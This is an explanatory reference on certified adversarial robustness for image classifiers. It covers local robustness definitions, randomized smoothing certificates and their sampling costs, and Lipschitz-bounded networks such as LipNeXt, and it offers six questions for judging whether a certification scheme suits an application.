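# How to judge whether a robustness certification scheme suits a real application

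## What a robustness certificate proves, and six questions to ask of it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every altered version of one particular input within stated limits, for example every photograph that differs from a given one by no more than a small amount in each pixel. A certification scheme is a method for producing such certificates, including any special training or wrapping of the model it requires. Certification here does not mean a regulator's approval of a product. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, observed that practitioners put vulnerable models into production anyway and have not widely adopted certified defences. Part of the reason may be that it is hard to tell whether a given scheme would help in a particular application.

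### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The schemes respond to neural networks' weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For every number in one photograph, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. This change is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so nobody can see the difference, yet GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reprints the picture.

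Such tiny steps matter because they add up. A neural network computes weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by εmn. With 100,000 inputs and a step of 0.007, the sum moves by 700m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can handle noise well and still misclassify attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier. After training on randomly noisy images, it still got 86.2% of the attacked images wrong, against 89.4% for the same kind of model without that training.

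The property that these attacks violate has an exact definition. Let F be a classifier that assigns one label to each input. Then F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two common norms are the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A certificate is a proof of the statement above for one x and one ε. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a scheme can prove the statement for that x.

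The definition compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the true label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label for everything, which earns a certificate on every input but is useless. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) instead requires F(x′) to equal the true label, which works on a test set but not in service, where nobody knows the true label. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the scheme certifies at a given radius.

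That figure means little without the radius. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) has a leaderboard that runs to August 2022. The best certified accuracy it lists on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is 68.2% for l-infinity changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale and 40.06% for changes of up to 8/255.

### A lower limit and an upper limit

A scheme is sound if it never certifies an input whose label can change within the radius. It is complete if it certifies every robust input, given enough time. When an incomplete scheme fails to certify an input, an adversarial example may exist, or the method may have been too crude to rule one out.

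Li and colleagues express the difference as an optimisation problem. The aim is to find the smallest lead that the network's score for the correct label has over its score for a rival label, across all permitted changes to the input. A method that finds the exact minimum is complete. A faster method computes a lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is above zero for every rival label, the input is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

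Deciding local robustness exactly is an NP-complete problem for the usual kind of network, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to prove even a fixed fraction of the true radius, which is the distance at which the output changes. Fast methods therefore give up tightness, which is how close the certified radius is to the true one.

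An attack gives an upper limit, and a certificate a lower limit, on the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. Suppose an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.8 from a photograph, and a certificate covers distances up to 0.3. The maximal safe radius is then between 0.3 and 0.8. A better attack might reduce the upper limit, and a tighter proof might raise the lower one. Likewise, over a whole test set, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

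The upper limit on robust accuracy has a poor record as a basis for trust. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on images produced by the attack itself, its error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This established only that robust accuracy was no higher than 82.1%. As Cullen and colleagues recount, researchers went on to develop multi-step attacks, others responded with a new defence, and that defence was attacked in turn. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the failure of a heuristic search does not support a claim about every possible input. A sound certificate does support such a claim within its radius, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

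### Three families of schemes

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take over the whole set of altered inputs. It certifies the input if the label stays the same even at the worst end of those limits. If the limits are too loose to decide, an exact search can split the problem into smaller cases and compute new limits for each. On small networks, the search can continue until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example.

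Developers build Lipschitz-bounded networks so that each layer has a known limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. The whole network therefore has a limit too, called its Lipschitz constant. If the winning label's score leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can close the gap, so checking the guarantee takes little more than one comparison.

Randomized smoothing does not analyze the model's internals, so it works with almost any architecture. It classifies many noisy copies of the input, returns the majority label, and derives a certificate from the size of the majority. Its certificates hold with high probability, typically 99.9%, whereas sound methods from the other two families give certainty.

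### Three moments of use

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages of a model's lifecycle at which it can be certified. A method that suits one stage may be useless at another.

In training, a developer builds the certification procedure, or something close to it, into the objective so that the finished network is easy to certify. The procedure must be differentiable and fast enough to run over thousands of batches. Li and colleagues found that models trained for one kind of verification often do badly under another. A network trained for smoothing predicts well on noisy images but can have very loose propagated bounds, while a network trained for bound propagation was not trained on noisy images. A buyer therefore cannot expect the published figures to hold if they combine a model from one scheme with the certification procedure from another.

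Before release, the developer can run the certifier on a held-out test set to measure certified accuracy. A slow method is tolerable because no user is waiting, but every input on which it times out counts against the model. The result describes the model's average behaviour and doesn't prove anything about individual inputs that arrive later.

For that, the certifier has to run on each input as it arrives in service, and speed is usually the deciding factor. Mangal and colleagues cite results from a 2021 competition in which the best methods for networks not trained with certification in mind needed as much as five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of inputs, even with a small network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when the network has been trained for it. That is a strong claim, and they favour Lipschitz-based training, but it is hard to dispute for any system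 that must respond in real time.

### What the papers leave out

Cullen and colleagues complain that papers on certification advertise the relative benefits of their methods but seldom give enough detail for users to judge resource demands, ease of deployment or performance on data like their own. Authors typically mention the hardware they used and sometimes the total running time, but they rarely compare resource demands between techniques. A production system may also have quite different bottlenecks from a research cluster. Cullen and colleagues want a shared framework for reporting resource requirements, computing time and how much of the work can run in parallel.

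The complaint is mostly fair, though Li and colleagues had already given practical advice: use complete verification on small models, usually linear bound propagation on larger ones, and smoothing for l1 or l2 changes on datasets the size of ImageNet. But that advice starts from the model and the norm, which is not where a hospital or a bank starts. Cullen and colleagues cite the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition as proof that controlled comparison is possible, and note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, in which all tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost with a time limit for every problem. Tools score points for correct proofs and counterexamples on already trained networks, which benchmark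 proposers submit before the organisers run the tools. The scores do not account for the resources needed to train a certifiable network or the accuracy lost in doing so.

Audit research has produced something closer to a checklist. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 publications, surveyed 128 practitioners about them, and added one more based on the replies. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The requirements include a defined claim, scope and set of disturbances, and they also cover trade-offs, data coverage, cost and monitoring after release. However, they concern robustness audits of every kind, and none addresses how close a proven radius is to the true one or whether a proof still holds on different hardware. Nobody has yet tested how well they work in a real audit.

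### Six questions

The six questions below are this reference's own synthesis of several sources. Questions 1, 3 and 6 come mostly from Cullen and colleagues, as does the demand for cost figures in question 4. Question 2 combines Li and colleagues' definition of probabilistic verification with a rounding problem that Ladner and colleagues describe. Question 5 is based on a theorem by Mangal and colleagues and on Cullen and colleagues' doubts about benchmark data.

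1. *Does the certified set contain what the attacker can do?* A scheme passes if the attacker can only add faint noise to the pixels and the certificate covers noise of that strength; it fails if the attacker can rotate the picture and the certificate covers only pixel noise. Most certificates cover every change up to a certain size in one norm, and real attackers have no reason to respect the norm. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the label from a red traffic light to a green one. That is a large change to one spot, so a certificate for small l-infinity changes does not reach it.

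Certificates also convert poorly from one norm to another. A theorem in Cullen and colleagues shows that an l2 certificate of radius r covers l-infinity changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 1 gives an l-infinity radius of about 0.0026, or two thirds of one step on the 8-bit scale, which is too small to cover the panda example. Worse, *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that large changes can produce adversarial images that themselves receive certificates. Mangal and colleagues still defend norm-bounded certificates as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and that the methods also work for some other changes, such as rotations within a limited angle.

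2. *Does the guarantee hold for the running system, and with what probability?* The proof concerns a mathematical function, while the product is a program on a chip. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic and that networks run in finite precision, so an input very close to a boundary can land on either side of it depending on the software. Earlier rounds of their competition allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance. Under that rule, a proof of a property and a counterexample to the same property could in principle both count as correct, and in 2026 the organisers tightened it.

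Smoothing certificates can be wrong by chance. At 99.9% confidence, a method may wrongly certify about one in a thousand of the inputs that are not robust, which is negligible for some services but a regular source of errors for others. A scheme passes this question if its proof allows for rounding on the actual hardware and the application can tolerate its error rate. It fails if the proof covers a different version of the network from the one customers get.

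3. *Is the bound tight, and is the proven radius large enough to matter?* A loose bound wastes robustness that the model really has. A tight bound on a fragile model merely confirms that the model is fragile. So the two halves of the question need separate answers, and the second depends on the application. Cullen and colleagues remark that a radius of 2 conveys little by itself, because in one dataset every other sample may lie within that distance and in another there may be none. They add that current radii are often too small to rule out invisible changes.

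For handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an l-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so Li and colleagues treat 0.5 as the natural limit and regard 93% certified accuracy at 0.3 as remarkable. A scheme passes if its radius is close to the distance at which attacks begin to succeed and larger than the changes that worry the user. It fails if known attacks on the application require larger changes than it covers.

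4. *What does it cost in training, checking time, memory and ordinary accuracy?* The sources disagree about smoothing. Mangal and colleagues consider it too expensive to run on each input in service, and point out that researchers usually test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images to save time. Cullen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the noisy copies can go to any number of processors at once and need only enough memory to hold the model, whereas bound propagation may need a single pass but a great deal of graphics memory. Both are right about different costs: more processors shorten the wait, but somebody still pays for all the copies.

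Certification can also reduce accuracy. Adding more noise in smoothing can increase the certified radius, but it also hides more of the image from the classifier. Mangal and colleagues argue that in theory there is no trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness when the classes lie far enough apart, because a function with both properties exists. They concede that training may not find it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety-critical or security-critical settings and cheaper diagnostic methods elsewhere, which seems sensible. A driving system needs a check that finishes before the next video frame arrives, so one that takes five minutes is unsuitable.

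5. *What does it assume about the data?* An individual certificate assumes nothing here, since it holds for its own input wherever that input came from. Certified accuracy is different. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is a lower limit on accuracy against every norm-bounded attacker, provided that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of an input. The theorem also speaks of the distribution that the test data came from, and a test set is only a sample of it. If the users' inputs come from somewhere else, the figure no longer applies to them. Cullen and colleagues object to the field's reliance on a few reference datasets for this reason. A scheme passes if the developers measured certified accuracy on recent inputs from the service itself, and fails if the only figure comes from holiday photographs and the product reads X-rays.

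6. *What will the system do with a certificate, or without one?* Mangal and colleagues mention two options for an input that gets no certificate: reject it, or flag it for a person. Cullen and colleagues ask whether the radius should also feed into later steps of an organisation's risk assessment, and suggest that for some smaller organisations it may be enough to record the certificates for auditors. The scheme passes if an uncertified input goes to someone with the time and knowledge to look at it, and fails if the system acts the same way whatever the certifier returns. Whether a certificate can reveal that an attack has already happened is a matter of dispute. Both options also give an attacker something to aim at, because anyone who can cause refusals at will can make the service useless without ever changing a label. Certificates can help an attacker too, by marking out where adversarial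 examples cannot be, and Cullen and colleagues would therefore show them only to people with trusted access to the model.

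## A photograph classifier certified by adding random noise

Suppose a website uses a large neural network to sort users' photographs. An attacker can alter a file before uploading it, and the network is far too big for an exact search. Randomized smoothing is the usual scheme here. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), it was then the only scheme that anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Lecuyer and colleagues had already certified an ImageNet classifier this way, but their formula understated the radius. Cohen and colleagues found the exact formula, and later work mostly starts from it.

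### How a vote becomes a radius

The scheme wraps the network, f, in a second classifier, g, which returns f's most common answer over many noisy copies of a photograph x. The noise is Gaussian, so each colour value moves by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is the noise level. If values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, a typical value moves by about 64 of the 256 grey levels, so the copies look very grainy. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the noise has an l2 length of about 97, while the changes that g can provably resist have a length of about 1. Cohen and colleagues' intuition is that the noise drowns out these much smaller changes.

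Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every picture whose l2 distance from x is less than

> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.58.

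The proof for two labels is short. The attacker shifts the picture by some change δ, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. All that the defender knows about f is that it gives the winning label to a share p_A of the original cloud. So Cohen and colleagues look for the worst f that fits this fact, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. It turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the winning label's share is

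> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f that fits the known share does at least as well.

The same worst case shows that no formula based only on the vote shares can certify a radius larger than R. For any shift longer than R, the flat-boundary classifier has exactly the observed vote shares at x but gives a different label after the shift. Someone who knows only the vote shares cannot rule out that f is this classifier. A real network's decision boundary is not flat, so g may well be robust beyond R, but proving it would take information about f other than the votes.

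The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f can correctly classify noisy photographs. A network trained only on clean photographs usually can't, because at a moderately high σ the noisy ones look nothing like its training data. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on photographs with the same noise added.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the scheme estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label. They use fresh copies because reusing the votes that selected the label would overstate its share. From the count they compute a lower confidence limit on p_A. This limit exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α, the error probability, which they set to 0.001. If the limit is above one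 half, the scheme substitutes it for p_A in the short formula and returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

If 80,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.796 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.21. If all n copies get the same label, the limit is still only α^(1/n), because the sample may have missed a few copies that would get a different one. With n = 100,000 and an error probability α of 0.001, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. No photograph can get a larger radius at these settings.

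Raising this ceiling by sampling more is hopeless beyond a certain point. Solving the all-votes formula for n at α = 0.001 gives these numbers of copies:

| Radius | Copies needed if all agree |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Cohen and colleagues round the figure for 4σ down to 100,000 copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with that many took them 110 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card of the time. At that speed, a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours per photograph. To certify larger changes, a developer has to raise σ instead.

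The short formula also wastes some information by treating all the labels other than the winner as one rival. It therefore certifies nothing when the winner has less than half of the votes, which can easily happen with a thousand possible labels and heavy noise. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with the full formula, which bounds the winner's and the runner-up's vote shares separately. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.58σ before any allowance for sampling error.

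Producing a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close to call, but on only 1% when it used 10,000 copies. These rates are for ordinary photographs. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain at a high rate. The certificate does not rule this out, because it covers only the label that g would give with unlimited samples.

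### A guarantee that can be wrong

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who build networks with deterministic certificates, argue in *LipNeXt* that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. They add that lowering the rate would take significantly more noisy copies. The concern about false certificates has a real basis, since a million certificates issued at the usual error probability may include a thousand false ones. An attacker who can submit the same file repeatedly also gets a new draw of noise each time, and so another chance of a false certificate.

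When all the votes agree, the number of copies needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error probability. Cutting α from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the number, from 100,000 to 200,000 in the example. A developer who cannot run that many can keep 100,000 copies and accept a maximum certified radius of 3.64σ instead of 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on α.

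Most false certificates also overstate the radius only slightly. Suppose that f mislabels two noisy copies in every 10,000, so that the true radius is 3.54σ. A unanimous vote among 100,000 copies would produce a certificate that is 8% too large, but the chance of such a vote is about one in 500 million. Larger overstatements from a unanimous vote are even rarer. A false certificate doesn't mean that the label is wrong.

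The scheme can't provide logical certainty, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. But deterministic proofs can also fail, through rounding errors on real hardware, and an ImageNet classifier that mislabels a third of ordinary photographs has a bigger problem than one bad certificate in a million. The computation required for sampling is a better reason to hesitate.

### Fewer copies

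*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses Cohen and colleagues' timing to calculate that certifying the 50,000 images usually used to test ImageNet classifiers would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. The site in the example would have to pay for 100,000 runs of its network to certify each upload.

The simplest way to save computation is to use fewer noisy copies and accept a smaller radius. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduced the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence. The loss depends on the picture. For a unanimous vote, the formula gives 3.20σ with 10,000 copies and 2.46σ with 1,000, losses of 16% and 35%. A picture whose winning class gets 80% of the votes loses only about 14%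 with 1,000 copies, because its radius depends much less on ruling out rare dissenting votes.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and derives reductions of two to three orders of magnitude in the number of copies "with minimal loss". The loss cannot be minimal for the most robust pictures, because with 100 copies even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.50σ, less than half of the original ceiling. This may not matter for a service that needs only a small radius. Such a service can also use methods that take fewer copies of easy pictures, or that stop as soon as the estimate of the radius has settled.

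Park and colleagues try to avoid using noisy copies in service. They run the full vote on a set of training pictures beforehand, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean picture alone. Because its predictions may be too high, they compare them with real votes on a separate calibration set and work out a safety margin. In service, they subtract the margin from the predicted share of the winning label and put the result into the short formula. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 runs of f, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version's. They estimate that after about 100,000 queries, the surrogate has saved as much computation as the preparation used.

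This saves a lot of computation, but it weakens the guarantee in a way that matters for security. An ordinary certificate holds wherever the picture came from, while the safety margin in *RRISE* is valid with high probability only for a new picture drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, which an attacker's picture is not. The surrogate is itself a neural network, and the calibration theorem does not rule out someone crafting a picture that makes its prediction far too confident. The method looks well suited to measuring how robust a stream of ordinary photographs is, but running the real vote would be safer for the uploads the site is worried about.

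### Less than one grey level

The l2 length of a change is hard to interpret, so Cohen and colleagues give examples. A change of length 1 could alter one value by the full 255 grey levels, 100 values by 25 each, or 1,000 values by 8 each. The last example is the relevant one for invisible attacks, because an attacker who wants to hide a change spreads it over the whole picture.

The r/√d rule for turning an l2 certificate into an l-infinity one is a special case of the theorem in Cullen and colleagues, which covers any pair of norms. An l_p norm raises the size of each value's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. In a picture with d values, an l_p certificate of radius r covers every l_q change up to

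> min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

The radius carries over unchanged if q is smaller than p and shrinks if q is larger, most of all for l-infinity, where 1/q is zero. At this picture size √d is about 388, so the best certificate at σ = 0.25 covers l-infinity changes of at most 0.95/388, or roughly 0.6 of one grey level, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

Changing every value by one full grey level has an l2 length of about 1.5, well beyond the 0.95 ceiling. The conversion is a worst-case guarantee, so g may withstand such an attack, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

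Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture produces a 56 by 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so σ can be up to four times larger at the higher resolution. The l2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √d, so the guaranteed change per value stays the same.

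The certificate does better against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. Changing one pixel from pure red to pure green is a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.41. No certificate at σ = 0.25 covers that, but at σ = 0.5 the largest certifiable radius is 1.91, so a picture with a nearly unanimous vote would be safe.

### The price of more noise

Doubling σ doubles the ceiling without a single extra copy, but f then has to recognise pictures through twice as much noise. Cohen and colleagues' results from 2019, for a ResNet-50 network, show what this costs:

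| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

The paper also reports 19% certified accuracy at radius 2. Its summary table lists that figure under σ = 0.5, which must be an error, because no certified radius at that noise level can exceed 1.91 with 100,000 noisy copies. All the certified figures come from 500 test photographs, so sampling error could move the 49% by about four points either way.

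Much of the later progress came from denoised smoothing, in which a separate model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any f, including a denoiser and a classifier joined together. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so they have already learned to estimate the noise in a picture. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, along with a ready-made classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet test photographs at radius 0.5, up from 49% in 2019.

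Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that a denoised picture is the original plus an error proportional to σ and to the denoiser's mistake in estimating the noise. When they added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and then denoised them, the results differed more from the originals as σ rose. A classifier trained on clean photographs has not been trained on such errors, so they searched for the noise that most impaired the classifier after denoising, and trained it on those cases. They claim the best certified accuracy so far for l2 changes on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Unlike Carlini and colleagues' method, theirs requires retraining the classifier.

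Ordinary accuracy still falls sharply. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from a BEiT classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly. The smoothed version with the best ordinary accuracy reached 70.0%, 60.0% and 48.0% at the three noise levels tested. Even at the lowest level, the site would lose almost 19 correct labels per 100 photographs in exchange for protection against changes that most users will never make.

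In the same experiments, denoising each noisy copy five times and taking a vote increased certified accuracy but reduced ordinary accuracy. The extra votes helped on easy pictures, where they raised the winning label's share of the vote and therefore the certified radius. A developer who chose a model by its certified accuracy alone would not notice the loss of accuracy on harder pictures.

Deterministic schemes need no sampling, but they do not yet match smoothing at these radii. The largest network in *LipNeXt* certifies 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1, less than smoothing did in 2019.

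### Attackers who ignore the norm

The uploader in the example can also rotate or shift a picture, and Cullen and colleagues note that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover either. Suppose neighbouring values in a photograph typically differ by ten grey levels. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel replaces every value with its neighbour's, which makes a change of l2 length 15, although nobody would notice it. A sticker in the scene that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by half the brightness range makes a change of length about 43. No setting in the table above certifies changes near either size.

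Researchers have extended smoothing to other norms and to geometric changes. Some versions delete parts of the input instead of adding noise, which suits defending against attackers who completely alter a few places. Each version certifies against its own kind of change. The defender has to choose which kinds to cover in advance, so an attacker can use any kind the defender left out.

Researchers have long disputed whether norm-bounded certificates are worth having at all. Mangal and colleagues, who defend them, report two opposing complaints. One is that the norm-bounded threat model is too weak, because real attackers can do things that it rules out. The other is that it is too strong, because it lets the attacker set every value of the input at will, and few real attackers have that much control. They answer that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is a minimal requirement and the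 foundation for robustness to anything else.

Whether the model is too strong depends on the application. The complaint is fair when the input comes from a camera that the attacker can't touch. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't choose the pixel values, so meeting the minimal requirement doesn't determine whether a classifier is safe from them. The complaint doesn't apply to the photograph site, where the attacker writes the file. Mangal and colleagues are right that a classifier which faint noise can fool is unsafe there, because anyone able to rotate the picture can also add the noise. However, meeting the minimal requirement removes only the easiest attack.

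For the photograph site, smoothing's small chance of error is acceptable, especially if the site doubles the sampling to reduce it to one in a million. The reason to turn the scheme down is that its certified set leaves out rotation, cropping and pasted objects, which are all easier for an uploader than computing adversarial noise. At σ = 0.25, the scheme also doesn't guarantee safety against a change of one grey level across the picture.

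## Image classifiers trained so that they can be certified

A user who wants certificates can look for a method that works on their existing model or train a new model to be certifiable, and the choice makes a large difference. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, without regard to certification. It labelled 88.67% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 72.41% when a standard set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 2/255. An exact verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test pictures and certified none of them. A second network of the same design, trained to be certifiable, reached a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

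Melis and colleagues put the first network's certified accuracy at about 0%. Ten pictures are too few to show that, because a verifier that could certify a quarter of all pictures would still fail on ten in a row about one time in 18. But the verifier clearly could not certify most of the robustness that the network showed under attack. The certifiable network labelled only 79.21% of ordinary pictures correctly.

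### A radius from two scores

Lipschitz-bounded networks have the simplest certificates. Suppose a network turns a picture x into a list of scores f(x), one for each label. It is 1-Lipschitz if moving the picture by some l2 distance never moves the list of scores by more than that distance:

> ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

Let m be the gap between the top two scores. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r can move the list of scores by at most r. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, t. That moves the list by √(t² + t²) = t√2, so t is at most r/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most 2t = r√2. The label cannot change as long as r√2 is less than m, which gives a certified radius of

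> R = m/√2.

A gap of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.28. The other labels score lower than the runner-up, so they need no separate check. If the network's Lipschitz constant is K instead of 1, a gap of m gives a radius of m/(K√2).

The developer calculates the constant once, after training. Each certificate then takes one ordinary prediction, which the network makes anyway, plus a subtraction and a division. Randomized smoothing needed 100,000 predictions per certificate.

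The bound on the whole network is the product of the bounds on its layers, so any excess in the layer bounds multiplies. If the bound on each of 32 layers is 10% too high, the product is 21 times too high and the certified radius 21 times too small. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because multiplying a vector by one doesn't change the vector's length, so their Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. But they are awkward to train, because an ordinary training step adjusts each entry separately and the resulting matrix is no longer orthogonal.

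### LipNeXt

Earlier designs kept each matrix orthogonal by rebuilding it from unconstrained numbers at every step, often with slow operations such as matrix inverses. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues instead rotate the existing matrix slightly at each step. The exact formula for the rotation is an infinite series, but the steps in large networks are so small that the first few terms are usually enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

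LipNeXt also removes the convolutions, the small sliding filters with which image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels. A filter on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped round, provably preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one position in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel moved.

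The resulting networks have between 64 million and 2 billion parameters. The table shows percentages for l2 radii. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Dataset | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
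| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training pictures | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training pictures | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

For radius 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with 2 billion parameters. Its ordinary accuracy is 41.0%, and its certified accuracy is 22.4%, which looks poor compared with smoothing.

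LipNeXt beats earlier Lipschitz networks except on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 without generated pictures. There, AOL, a design from 2022, certifies 49.0% of pictures and SLL, from 2023, certifies 47.1%. Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception, but their results show both ahead of LipNeXt. AOL labels only 71.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and certifies fewer than LipNeXt at the smaller radii, so it would suit only a user who worries mainly about larger changes.

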